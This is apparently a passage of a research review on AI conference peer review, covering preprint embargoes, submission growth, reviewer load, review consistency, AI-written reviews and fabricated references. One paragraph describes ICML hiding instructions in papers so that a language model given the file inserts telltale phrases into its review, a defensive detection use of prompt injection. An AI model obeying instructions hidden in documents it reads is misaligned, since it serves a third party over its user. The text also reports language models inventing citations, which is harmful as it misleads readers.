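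ACL adopted a working group's recommendation to end the embargo on 12 January 2024, effective from the 15 February deadline. Elazar and colleagues had questioned the embargo's main justification in a preprint the previous June, but they don't know whether their work influenced the decision. In place of the embargo, ACL requires authors to say whether a preprint exists and asks reviewers to disclose what they already know about a paper. ACL Rolling Review then gives priority to reviews from people who don't know who wrote it. Junior authors no longer have to wait to post their work, but the policy depends on honest answers and on finding enough experts who have not seen the paper. For this reason, ACL warns authors against publicising their work too widely.

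Early posting increased sharply after the repeal. Pranav and colleagues found that the share of papers published at ACL venues with a preprint online before the submission deadline rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 47.8% in 2025. In 2019 the share was just under 8% both for the top 50 institutions and for those ranked below 250. By 2025 it was 52% for the top 50 and 36% for the lower-ranked group. If preprints help authors in review, authors at top institutions now benefit more often.

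Pranav and colleagues also surveyed 75 language researchers, and 76% agreed that public preprints favour authors at well-resourced institutions. Only 20% thought that posting preprints affected the acceptance of their own papers. The respondents were volunteers, and more than half belonged to groups for under-represented researchers, so they may not reflect the field. Pranav and colleagues concluded that the embargo had failed to protect under-represented authors, but nearly all of their review data come from after its repeal, so the data can't show whether bias was lower while it was in force.

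Restricting publicity is a milder approach. The *Reviewer Guidelines* for CVPR 2022, a computer vision conference, set a "Social Media Silence Period" from 19 October 2021, four weeks before the submission deadline, until the decisions on 2 March 2022. Authors could still post to arXiv and get a date stamp, but they could not promote the paper to reviewers who might be following them. The rule limits the advantage of researchers with large audiences, but for more than four months it also denies lesser-known authors a way to get noticed. Readers can still find the paper in arXiv's daily emails.

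The table compares these rules with the latest ones at NeurIPS and ICLR.

| Conference | Can authors post a named preprint during review? | Related rules |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, 2018 to January 2024 | No | Earlier preprints allowed if declared and not publicised further |
| ACL, since January 2024 | Yes | Authors declare preprints, and reviewers disclose what they know |
| CVPR 2022 | Yes | No promotion on social media until the decision |
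| NeurIPS 2026 | Yes | Reviewers must not look for preprints, and "aggressive advertising" may break the rules |
| ICLR 2027 | Yes, even a nearly identical version | The submission must not refer to the preprint explicitly |

NeurIPS (2026) says its rules are meant to give authors a date stamp and let them share work promptly while protecting double-blind review. A reviewer who accidentally finds a preprint can still review the paper. Telling reviewers not to search for preprints places no burden on authors, but it is hard to enforce. Rastogi and colleagues noted that neither ICML nor EC had a clear policy on searching in 2021, so some reviewers who searched may not have realised it was a problem. They also suggested that authors use a different title and a reworded abstract for the submission, to make the preprint harder to find.

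ICLR will reveal who wrote each 2027 submission, including rejected ones, after the decisions on 9 December 2026. Its organisers argue on ICLR's blog that people who ask others to spend time reviewing a paper should be willing to put their names to it whatever the outcome. The policy also means that a rejected paper's authors will already be public when they submit it to the next conference, even if they never posted a preprint.

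## Can peer review keep up with the number of AI papers?

Conferences have so far found several reviewers for nearly every AI paper, but submissions are growing much faster than the number of people qualified to judge them. ICML's submissions doubled in 2026, and ICLR's seem to have tripled for 2027. Even before this surge, when two committees judged the same papers, one rejected about half of those the other accepted.

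### How fast are submissions growing?

The table gives main-track figures for five large conferences. NeurIPS published its figures in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML (2026) and ICLR (2026) published their own 2026 figures, and the ICML count for 2025 comes from Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, an independent tally. AAAI, which covers all of AI, and CVPR announced their figures to authors.

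| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |
| ICLR 2025 | about 11,600 | about 3,700 | 32% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| AAAI 2025 | 12,957 | 3,032 | 23.4% |
| AAAI 2026 | 23,680 | 4,167 | 17.6% |
| CVPR 2025 | 13,008 | 2,878 | 22.1% |

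A conference's acceptance rate depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR's 27.4% acceptance rate is a share of all valid submissions, including 5,042 that authors withdrew and 779 that the organisers rejected without full consideration. ICLR accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that got a decision on their merits.

The best available figure for ICLR 2027 is about 60,000 submissions. It comes from a Mastodon post by Hiemstra (2026), who shared a table by the AI researcher Denny Zhou and Zhou's remark that ICLR 2027 had drawn more papers than all earlier years combined. The table's last entry, 55,972 for 2026, is probably the running total since 2013, which would fit Zhou's remark. It can't be the count for 2026 alone. ICLR has not confirmed the 60,000 figure, so it is best treated as approximate.

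Until 2025, conferences and arXiv grew at similar rates. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 21,575 in 2025, or 24% a year, while arXiv papers with a CS primary category rose by 22% a year. ICLR grew faster over a longer period. Paper Copilot's *iclr statistics* lists 1,013 submissions for 2018, which implies growth of about 45% a year up to 2026, but ICLR was still a young conference in 2018 and was attracting authors from older ones.

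In 2026, conference submissions grew faster than arXiv papers. ICML's submissions rose by 104% and ICLR's by roughly 200%, while Contaldi found 33% more arXiv papers with a CS listing in the first nine months of the year.

### The load on reviewers

The average number of reviews that each reviewer must write is

L = S × k ÷ R

where S is the number of papers under review, k the number of reviews per paper and R the number of reviewers. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, or 4.2 each. Leaving out the papers that the organisers rejected at the start, each submission got about four.

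At four reviews per paper, 60,000 submissions would need 240,000 reviews. ICLR's 2026 reviewers would have to write 13 each, or the conference would need about 57,000 reviewers to keep the load at 4.2 reviews per person. Assuming a careful review takes four hours, reviewing for this one conference would take more than 500 years of full-time work.

The number of reviewers is growing more slowly than the number of submissions. According to ICLR's fact sheet, the conference had 18,325 reviewers in 2025 and 21,674 in 2026, a rise of 18%, while submissions rose by 68%. The reviewer counts probably include people who never delivered a review. The number of area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, nearly doubled from 823 to 1,634. ICML's organisers also say that their pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions.

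Resubmission multiplies the work. Suppose that a conference accepts a share a of its papers and that authors send a share r of the rejected ones to another conference with the same acceptance rate. A paper then goes through an average of

E = 1 ÷ (1 − r(1 − a))

rounds of review. With a = 0.27 and r = 0.7, E is about 2, so each paper uses up eight reviews, and half of the submissions at any conference are papers that another committee has already turned down. If authors never gave up, E would be 3.7. Real papers differ in quality and authors revise them between rounds, so these are only rough figures. But they show why submission counts overstate the number of new papers. arXiv counts a paper once however often conferences reject it.

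### Would a second committee accept the same papers?

NeurIPS has twice tested its own decisions by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two committees that worked independently. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the programme in 2014, described the first test in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). It covered 166 papers:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
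|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Most of the papers they agreed on were rejections, and the second committee rejected half of the 44 papers that the first accepted.

The 2021 test was five times as large, with 882 papers. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reported that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. If each committee had accepted about 23% of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35% of papers and rejected 77% of each other's choices. Peer review was therefore much better than chance, but many papers were close enough to the acceptance threshold that the decision depended on who reviewed them. NeurIPS submissions more than doubled between the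 two tests and again afterwards. If the 50.6% rate still held in 2025, a second committee would have rejected about 2,700 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted.

Cortes and Lawrence also followed the 2014 papers for several years. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations, but among rejected papers, those with higher scores later got more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying the best ones.

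Unreliable decisions also create more work for reviewers. In the 2021 test, a rejected paper had a 15% chance of acceptance by the other committee. An author who sent a rejected paper unchanged to three more conferences, with a 15% chance at each, would have a 39% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.85³). ICML's organisers describe a cycle in which noisy scores encourage authors to submit more borderline papers, hoping to get lucky, and those papers take up reviewers' time.

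A leak at ICLR 2026 provided a more limited check. Someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website OpenReview and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large part of the conference. Reports of threats and collusion followed. ICLR reset the scores to what they were before the discussion with authors and gave every paper a new area chair, who had to infer how that discussion would have ended. The relationship between scores and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years. But the new area chairs worked from the same reviews, so this result provides little evidence about whether different reviewers would have agreed.

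### How many reviews are written by AI?

In November 2025, Pangram Labs, the company behind the detector described earlier, estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. It ran the detector on all of the roughly 75,800 reviews on OpenReview and classed 15,899 as fully AI-generated. More than half of the reviews showed some sign of AI use.

False alarms probably contribute little to the 21%. When Pangram ran its detector on ICLR reviews from before ChatGPT, it classed none as fully AI-generated and wrongly marked about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI. Pangram sells the detector and ran these tests itself, but even if one review in 1,000 were wrongly classed as fully AI-generated, that would account for only 76 of the 15,899 flagged reviews. Missed cases are more likely to matter. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram missed 6.5% of abstracts that GPT-5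 had rewritten, and the same miss rate here would raise the share to about 22%.

ICLR ran two AI-text detectors on every review, told area chairs which reviews both had classified as entirely machine-written, and left them to judge whether those reviews were any good. It did not punish reviewers based on detector results alone, because a detector cannot show who did the thinking behind a review or a paper.

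ICML went further and hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, so that a language model given the file would insert telltale phrases into its review. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because an author had broken the rules on AI when reviewing other people's work. This method seldom leads to false accusations, but it catches only reviewers who upload the file and don't notice the odd phrase.

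Reviewers admitted to much more. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) set out two policies in advance. One banned language models entirely, and the other let reviewers use them for limited help, such as understanding the paper. The organisers assigned the policies at random to a subset of papers and reviewers, and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reported the results. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use.

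The choice of policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence. Reviews under the looser policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. The trial compared two rules that many people broke, not reviews with and without AI, so it doesn't show that AI makes no difference to reviewing. But it does suggest that a ban organisers can't enforce has little effect on which papers get in.

ICLR 2027 lets reviewers use AI but asks for evidence of their own judgement. According to *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reviewers who use a model to write or edit any part of a review must also submit the assessment they first wrote alone and their full exchanges with the model. ICLR may reject all of a reviewer's own papers if their review contains fabrications or is poor.

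The first reviews came out in November 2026 and drew many complaints. Jiaxin Pei of the University of Texas at Austin argued that AI reviewers fail to distinguish a paper's limitations from flaws that undermine it. A model can list a hundred limitations of even the best paper, and an author then faces demands for experiments that would not change the conclusion. Another researcher, Artur Chakhvadze, received a review from someone who admitted to not knowing the subject well enough. Chakhvadze welcomed the honesty and blamed the process that had assigned the paper. These are individual complaints, and people with good reviews rarely post about them, but one would expect some unqualified reviewers when a conference needs three times as many reviewers.

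### Can official AI reviews help?

Some conferences now use AI openly. At ICLR 2025, a language model commented privately on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, pointing out vague or mistaken remarks before authors saw the reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reported that 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, and that blinded readers found the revised versions more informative. Such feedback may improve reviews, but it adds a task for reviewers and does not reduce the number of reviews they have to write.

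AAAI went further in 2026 and gave each of the roughly 23,000 papers in full review one AI-written review, labelled as such and without a score. In its survey, authors and committee members rated these reviews above human ones on several points, including technical accuracy. These ratings don't show that the AI reviews were correct, and human reviewers still did their usual share of the reviewing. AISTATS, a smaller machine learning conference, also scheduled an AI review for authors alongside the human ones in November 2026.

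Google's Paper Assistant Tool gives authors comments on their papers before they submit. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026), by ICLR's organisers and Google, reports results from earlier conferences. At STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, 94% of participants found the comments helpful. At ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results ran new experiments. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond. If the answers are typical, the tool catches real errors before they take up a reviewer's time, though better-prepared papers still need reviews.

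An AI reviewer could replace a human only if its judgement were stable and sound. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI-generated reviews of ICLR papers. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same scores in all ten runs for only 56.5% of papers. This is a strict test, because a model that gave its usual score 94.4% of the time, independently in each run, would match it across all ten runs for only about 56% of papers (0.944¹⁰). Such a model may be more consistent than a pair of human reviewers, but it could also make the same mistake in every run.

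### Caps, duties, fees and lotteries

Conferences have mostly responded by limiting submissions and requiring authors to review. The table shows some of the latest rules. A "qualified" author has the publications that the conference requires of its reviewers.

| Venue | Limit per author | Papers with no qualified author |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers | At most one per author |
| CVPR 2027 | 25 papers | At most one per author |
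| ACL Rolling Review, from October 2026 | – | Lottery for spare reviewing capacity |
| STOC 2027 | 5 papers | – |

According to ICLR's organisers, fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026, so the general limit affects very few people. About 20% of submissions had no qualified author, and about 40% of those came from people with several such papers. The one-paper rule could therefore have removed less than 8% of all submissions (0.20 × 0.40), because each of these people could still submit one. The organisers expected these shares to be much higher in 2027, but even then a cap of this kind can't offset a threefold rise.

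The case for singling out these papers is that ICLR had accepted them at about half the usual rate. But some were excellent, and the organisers concede that the rule hurts established researchers from other fields and junior researchers with a backlog of good work. The rule also gives newcomers a reason to offer authorship to a qualified researcher who did not work on the paper. ICLR rejects excess papers at random, so an author over the limit can't choose which ones to lose. CVPR introduced its own version of the one-paper rule for 2027.

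Requiring authors to review should, in principle, increase the supply of reviews in proportion to submissions. At ICLR 2027, every paper with a qualified author must provide someone to review at least three others, and anybody on three or more submissions must review at least six, 机器之心 reports. Someone with one paper contributes three reviews for it, slightly fewer than the four a paper received in 2026. Someone with three papers contributes two reviews for each, and someone with twenty may contribute as few as 0.3. The people who submit the most are therefore required to do the fewest reviews per paper, although co-authors with their own reviewing duties make up some of the difference.

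The language conferences have gone furthest in limiting the reviewing load. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) limits the number of papers under review to what reviewers can handle. A paper submitted with a qualified reviewer or chair goes to review, and the rest enter a lottery for any remaining places. ACL adopted the policy after receiving about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. The limit keeps the load manageable, but a newcomer who loses the lottery gets no review, however good the paper. ACL plans a mentorship scheme to help people qualify.

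ICML has tried to discourage weak submissions instead. Under its 2026 rule against "thinly sliced contributions", reviewers treat an author's other submissions as prior work when they judge how much each paper adds. Authors with several submissions also rank them, which helps the committee spot reviews that are inconsistent with these rankings. Fees are rarer, but IJCAI, another general AI conference, charged $100 per paper in 2026 and waived the fee when none of a paper's authors had another submission there. The waiver can spare a student with a single paper, but $100 is probably too little to deter a well-funded laboratory.

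STOC 2027 is trying to make authors publicly accountable for their work. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference limits authors to five submissions each, publishes every submission with its authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. Submissions still at least doubled, from about 800 at each of the two previous editions to 1,665 on the public list in November 2026, though there might have been even more without the rules. The videos may also help reviewers more than they deter authors, since reviewers can see whether the author understands the proof.

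Some of the new checks need reviewers' time as well. In 2026 ICLR searched submissions for references to papers that don't exist, a common sign of careless AI use. The software raised many false alarms, so at least three people looked at each paper it flagged. Hiemstra suggests that conferences invite speakers instead of taking open submissions, and that all papers are posted online.

### Do preprints relieve peer review or add to its load?

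Preprints could reduce reviewers' workload, because an author with an audience can reach readers without a conference's approval and might skip review or resubmit less often. Some do, including companies that release papers only as preprints. But NeurIPS submissions give no sign that authors were turning away from conferences. They were equivalent to 15% of arXiv's CS articles in 2021 and 16% in 2025, and that percentage should have fallen if many authors were submitting less. It might have been higher still without arXiv, so the figures don't rule out some reduction in reviewers' work.

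The purposes of peer review help to explain why. ICLR's organisers list four: picking out the findings that deserve attention, improving papers, showing outsiders which work is credible, and helping institutions decide on jobs and grants. Giving people access to papers is not among them, so a student whose preprint has a thousand readers may still need an acceptance from ICLR to get a job.

Preprints could also increase the reviewing load. They let other groups build on a result within weeks, which produces more papers, and the fear of being scooped may push authors to submit sooner. The repeal of ACL's embargo in January 2024 allows a rough test, because early posting more than doubled at ACL's venues between 2023 and 2025. If early posting generated many additional submissions, language conferences should have grown faster than others. EMNLP, one of the largest, grew by 67%, from 4,909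 submissions in 2023 to 8,174 in 2025, while NeurIPS, which had no such policy change, grew by 75%. Interest in the two fields may have changed for other reasons, but a large effect of early posting would probably have shown up.

A preprint-first culture doesn't by itself produce exponential growth. High-energy physicists have posted nearly all their papers on arXiv since the late 1990s, and their output stayed fairly flat for years afterwards.

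The latest surge is also too large to consist mainly of preprints. In September 2026, about when ICLR received its 60,000 submissions, arXiv received 19,618 papers with a CS listing. Even if all of them were ICLR submissions, two-thirds of ICLR's papers would not have appeared on arXiv that month. Authors may have posted some of the rest earlier or later, but most of the new load seems to come from papers they submitted for review before posting them to arXiv, if they posted them at all.

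The evidence best fits causes common to arXiv and the conferences. More people do AI research, their careers depend on publications, and AI tools now make papers quicker to produce. ICLR's organisers note that much of the growth came before AI tools were capable enough to matter, so the number of researchers must explain much of it. The doubling and tripling of submissions in 2026 is too sudden to be explained by more researchers alone, and the timing suggests AI agents, as it does for arXiv. Conferences may have grown faster than arXiv because rejected papers are resubmitted to them, and because newcomers can submit without the endorsement that arXiv requires. No conference has published the data needed to separate these causes, such as how many submissions are new, were rejected elsewhere or were already online.

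## How do preprints change what AI papers cite?

Papers posted early receive more citations, but this is probably partly because authors have more reason to post their better work early. AI papers cite much newer work than they did a decade ago, but the field's rapid growth can explain most of the change. A more recent problem is references to nonexistent papers, which language models sometimes invent. These references are at least as common in peer-reviewed biomedical papers as in biology preprints, so posting before review is unlikely to be the main cause.

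### Does an early preprint bring more citations?

Some authors expect it to. In the 2017 survey of language researchers, 32% said they posted preprints to maximise a paper's citation count.

Feldman, Lo and Ammar (2018), in *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints*, tested this on 4,392 papers from 16 computer science conferences between 2007 and 2016. All the papers had passed peer review and all were on arXiv, but some authors had posted before the conference's decision and others afterwards. Decision dates were hard to find for some conferences, so they counted a paper as early if it was on arXiv within 28 days of the submission deadline. They modelled the number of citations y that a paper received in the calendar year after the conference:

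E[y] = exp(w₀ + w₁·early + w₂·time + author + conference)

The variable "early" is 1 for papers posted early and 0 for the rest, and "time" is the number of years between posting and the start of the year in which they counted citations. The last two terms adjust for how widely cited the best-known author was and for the conference. Because of the exponential, each term multiplies the expected number of citations. The estimate of w₁ was 0.503, and e^0.503 is 1.65, so early papers received 65% more citations than the rest (95% confidence interval 41% to 94%). The advantage was 75% when they counted only citations that came from other authors and played an important part in the citing paper.

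*Is preprint the future of science?* gives a broader estimate, based on 69.4 million papers from all disciplines. Papers with preprints received about twice as many citations on average and became public 14 months earlier than their peer-reviewed versions. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of posting early from the effect of posting at all, and it provides little evidence about computer science in particular.

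There are three main explanations for such differences. A preprint is available earlier, so people have longer to find and cite it. It is free, so more people can read it. Or authors choose to post their better papers, which would have attracted more citations anyway. Different comparisons rule out different explanations:

| Comparison | Explanation it rules out | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
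| Average citations of papers with and without a preprint | None | All three |
| Early and late posting, with every paper on arXiv | Free access, for the most part | Earlier availability, better papers |
| Citations counted from each paper's first public appearance | Earlier availability | Free access, better papers |
| Random choice of which authors post early | Better papers | Earlier availability, free access |

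Feldman and colleagues used the second design and tried to control for earlier availability by adding time on arXiv to the model. An extra year online was associated with only 19% more citations, which was not statistically significant. But a paper's posting date determines both its time on arXiv and whether it counts as early, so the model can't fully separate the two. Some of the 65% may still come from earlier availability.

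Free access seems to affect citations least. Feldman and colleagues cite Henk Moed's 2007 study of arXiv's condensed matter section, which found a strong quality bias and an effect of earlier availability, but no effect of free access. Free access should matter even less in machine learning, where most papers are free to read.

The ICLR study by Elazar and colleagues used the third design and found that papers posted early still received more than twice as many citations as similar papers posted later. A head start can't explain that gap, and free access can't either, because all ICLR submissions are public. The remaining explanations are that the early papers were better or that posting them under their authors' names brought them more attention.

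Only a randomised experiment could properly separate those two. Feldman and colleagues suggested one in which authors agree to post early if a conference selects them at random. The end of ACL's embargo in 2024 comes fairly close to such an experiment, since one could compare how citations to ACL conference papers changed afterwards with how they changed for conferences whose rules stayed the same.

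Posting a paper doesn't guarantee citations. Lin and colleagues found that preprints that were never published had a median of one citation, compared with ten for published ones. More than a third of the unpublished preprints had none, compared with about a tenth of the published ones. Reviewers presumably rejected many weak papers, so publication itself may not explain the whole difference.

### Attention and popular topics

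In a study of 4,606 preprints from 2010 and 2011, Shuai and others found that attention to nearly 70% of the papers peaked within five days of submission (described in Shimada, Kazama and colleagues, 2021). Papers with more mentions on Twitter also had more downloads and more early citations. The correlations were moderate, and they don't show that tweets cause citations, because an exciting paper would attract both.

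That study dealt mostly with astrophysics, particle physics and mathematics. Shimada and colleagues later collected 3.1 million tweets about arXiv papers, posted up to January 2020, and found that computer science became the most mentioned field in 2018. Its mentions grew much faster than its submissions. The tweets covered 981,865 papers, about 60% of everything on arXiv. About 74% of the tweets received no likes, and only 11% of the 587,000 users involved had a tweet about a paper liked or retweeted by another user. A tweet therefore does little for an author unless someone with an audience shares it.

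This concentration matters for the argument about anonymous review because, if a few well-connected people decide which preprints others notice, early posting helps authors who know those people more than it helps unknown students.

Citations also vary widely among arXiv's categories. Zhang, Kostikova and colleagues (2023) examined 47,331 AI papers posted between January and September 2023. To compare papers of different ages, they ranked each one by how many standard deviations its citation count was above the average for papers from the same week. The language category, cs.CL, was the primary category for only 16% of the papers but for half of the top 40. Machine learning (cs.LG) and computer vision (cs.CV) each had more than a quarter of all the papers.

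That doesn't mean authors can gain citations by choosing cs.CL. In 2023 the category included the most sought-after topic, large language models, which were the subject of 90% of its papers in the top 40. The first on the list, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, had 1,573 citations by late October, while papers posted in May averaged fewer than two. American companies were heavily over-represented in the top 40. Some of the most cited preprints therefore came from authors who already had a large audience, and a few such papers can raise the average for all preprints without benefiting a typical author.

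### How often do papers cite preprints?

The best recent count covers biology. Miura and Sakata (2026), in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, matched about three million preprints from six servers to the reference lists of long-established journals. At the peak in 2021, about 18% of the articles in those journals cited at least one preprint that a journal later published, and nearly 19% cited at least one that no journal had published two years after posting.

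Citing any preprint at all is a low bar for an article with dozens of references. Miura and Sakata therefore also compared preprints' share of references with their share of all the works that authors could have cited:

ratio = observed share of references ÷ share of citable works

Preprints' share of biologists' references was only about 0.05 to 0.1 times their share of citable works, so biologists cited preprints 10 to 20 times less often than they would have if they had treated them like journal articles. The ratio rose steeply from 2014 as preprints became more acceptable to cite, then fell by about half between 2021 and 2022.

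The ratio is probably much higher in AI, where early posting is so common. In the 2017 survey of language researchers, 86% read preprints at least sometimes and 54% cited them at least sometimes. Almost all respondents who tended not to cite preprints said they preferred the published version if there was one. But the survey measured habits, not reference counts, and it predates the recent boom.

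References to preprints in AI papers are difficult to count because a paper cited from arXiv may also have been peer reviewed. Journals and conferences eventually published most of the computer science preprints in Lin and colleagues' sample. An author may cite the arXiv version without noticing that a conference accepted the paper a year earlier. Counting that citation as a reference to unreviewed work overstates how much AI research relies on such work. When citation databases merge the two versions, readers can no longer tell from the count which one the author cited.

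Citing an outdated preprint can also mislead readers. *PreprintResolver* (2023) warns that authors may cite information that has since changed, partly because preprint servers often don't link to the published paper. Its software searches four databases for the published version of an arXiv preprint, but searching by title can fail because some authors change the title before publication. If the reference includes the arXiv version number, readers can at least check whether the authors have since revised or withdrawn the paper.

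### Have references become more recent?

References in AI papers have become much more recent. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), by Singh and colleagues, examined 71,500 language research papers from 1990 to 2021. They called the tendency to cite too little good older work "citational amnesia". They acknowledged that this can't be measured directly, because deciding which older work is good and relevant takes expert judgement. Instead, they measured the age of references, which is the number of years between the cited paper and the citing one. Language papers cited older and older work until 2014, and then the trend reversed.

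In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) examined whether this was specific to language research by collecting the references of about 300,000 arXiv papers in 15 categories. The table shows the average age of references, in years, for eight of those categories.

| Primary category | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (cs.AI) | 17.61 | 7.24 |
| Language (cs.CL) | 10.90 | 6.15 |
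| Machine learning (cs.LG) | 10.91 | 7.61 |
| Computer vision (cs.CV) | 9.54 | 5.93 |
| Cryptography and security (cs.CR) | 9.71 | 7.59 |
| Data structures and algorithms (cs.DS) | 12.95 | 14.23 |
| Particle physics phenomenology (hep-ph) | 10.34 | 13.66 |
| Analysis of differential equations (math.AP) | 14.93 | 17.17 |

The average age of references fell sharply in all four AI categories, so the change is not limited to language research. The fall in cs.AI is exaggerated because 2013 was an unusual year. The average was already down to 12.21 in 2014, and it fell by 41% from then to 2022, about the same as in cs.CL. References got older in algorithms, particle physics and mathematics.

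Nguyen and Eger attribute the pattern to how fast AI research produces new results. Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose that authors choose references at random from everything ever published in their field, with no preference for new work. If the number of papers has always grown at a continuous rate g, the share of papers of age a is proportional to e^(−ga), and the average age of a reference is

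average age = 1 ÷ g

At arXiv's long-run growth rate of 9% a year, g is 0.086 and the average reference is 11.6 years old. Fernando Pereira estimated that language research quadrupled between 2010 and 2017, which implies growth of 22% a year. At that rate, g is 0.198 and the average reference is 5.1 years old. The share of references from the previous five years would be 63%, up from 35% at the slower rate. According to Nguyen and Eger, Singh and colleagues found a share of just over 60% in language papers.

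This calculation is only a rough guide, because authors don't choose references at random and a field that speeds up would approach the lower average gradually. Still, it shows that references can become this recent without anyone losing interest in older work.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Citation Amnesia*. They sampled papers from 20 fields in the OpenAlex database and measured the share of references more than ten years old. In language research the share fell by 12.8% from its 2015 peak, and in machine learning by 5.5%. But it also fell by 4.6% in linguistics, by 2.8% in mathematics and by 2.2% on average across all fields. They concluded that many fields were neglecting older work and that growth in the number of papers was not the main reason.

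Their evidence on growth is weak. To adjust for it, Wahle and colleagues divided the average age of references by the logarithm of the number of papers, V:

adjusted age = average age ÷ log(V + 1)

Because the adjustment divides by a number that rises with the number of papers published a year, the adjusted age falls whenever a field grows, even if its references stay the same age. If a field doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 papers a year and its references still averaged ten years old, its adjusted age would fall by 7%. So the fall in adjusted ages doesn't show that reference ages would have declined without growth.

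Both studies found that references became more recent in AI and that AI changed more than other fields, but they differ on how much. Nguyen and Eger report that references at least ten years old fell from 14% of the total in cs.CL to below 4%, a far larger drop than 12.8%. The 14% looks too low, because if the other 86% of references averaged five years old, the old ones would have to average 47 years to give the overall mean of 10.9. Reference ages outside AI fell only slightly in Wahle and colleagues' data, and some of those falls began only around 2020, so they may conflict little with the rising ages in the table.

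Authors can cite more old papers even as the share of old references falls, because reference lists have grown. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, found that the average NeurIPS paper had about 11 references in 1987 and 61 in 2022, before falling to 55 by 2024. If a list of 11 references included three old papers and a list of 61 included six, the share of old papers would fall from 27% to 10% while their number doubled.

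Wahle and colleagues suggest that preprint servers have contributed to the trend by making new papers available immediately. The effect is probably small. If a preprint appears about 14 months before the published version, citing preprints could directly lower the average age of references by at most a little over a year, but in cs.CL it fell by almost five years. Particle physicists posted nearly all their papers on arXiv throughout this period, yet their references got older. Preprints may have contributed indirectly by helping AI research grow faster, but no study described here measures that.

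### How many references are fabricated?

Language models sometimes invent references that look real, and some authors paste them into papers without checking. Researchers can measure how often this happens by confirming individual cases by hand, or by estimating the total from how many more references match no known paper now than before ChatGPT.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, took the second approach with 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They searched for each reference's title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources, such as news articles, and to correct badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% of references unmatched, which they looked for on Google Scholar.

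Some genuine references fail all these steps, for example because a database lacks a foreign-language journal. The share of unmatched references was low and fairly stable before ChatGPT, so Zhao and colleagues treated it as the normal error rate and counted only the increase since November 2022 as fabrication. The table gives their estimates for August 2025.

| Collection | Contents | Fabricated share of references |
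|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Biology preprints | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Working papers, mainly in social science and law | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed biomedical papers | 0.27% |

The arXiv papers in the study had about 30 references each, so 0.39% means one fabricated reference for every eight or nine papers. The rate was higher in computer science than in mathematics or physics. Projecting the trend to December gave about 147,000 fabricated references across the four collections in 2025.

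This method estimates a total and can't show that any particular reference is fake. If u₀ is the share of references that went unmatched before ChatGPT and ε is the increase since then, the chance that an unmatched reference is fabricated is

p = ε ÷ (ε + u₀)

If the baseline were 0.3%, for example, and the increase 0.39%, p would be 57%, so more than four in ten accusations would be wrong. As a check, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection. The *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports that the share that proved fabricated was broadly consistent with the estimates.

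Three audits of peer-reviewed computer science papers counted individual cases. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined fabricated references at NeurIPS. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) searched all the papers from three language conferences, including workshop papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covered research on computing education.

| Audit | Venues | Result |
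|---|---|---|
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | NeurIPS 2025 | 100 fabricated references in 53 accepted papers |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 and 2025 | Nearly 300 papers with at least one, half of them at EMNLP 2025 |
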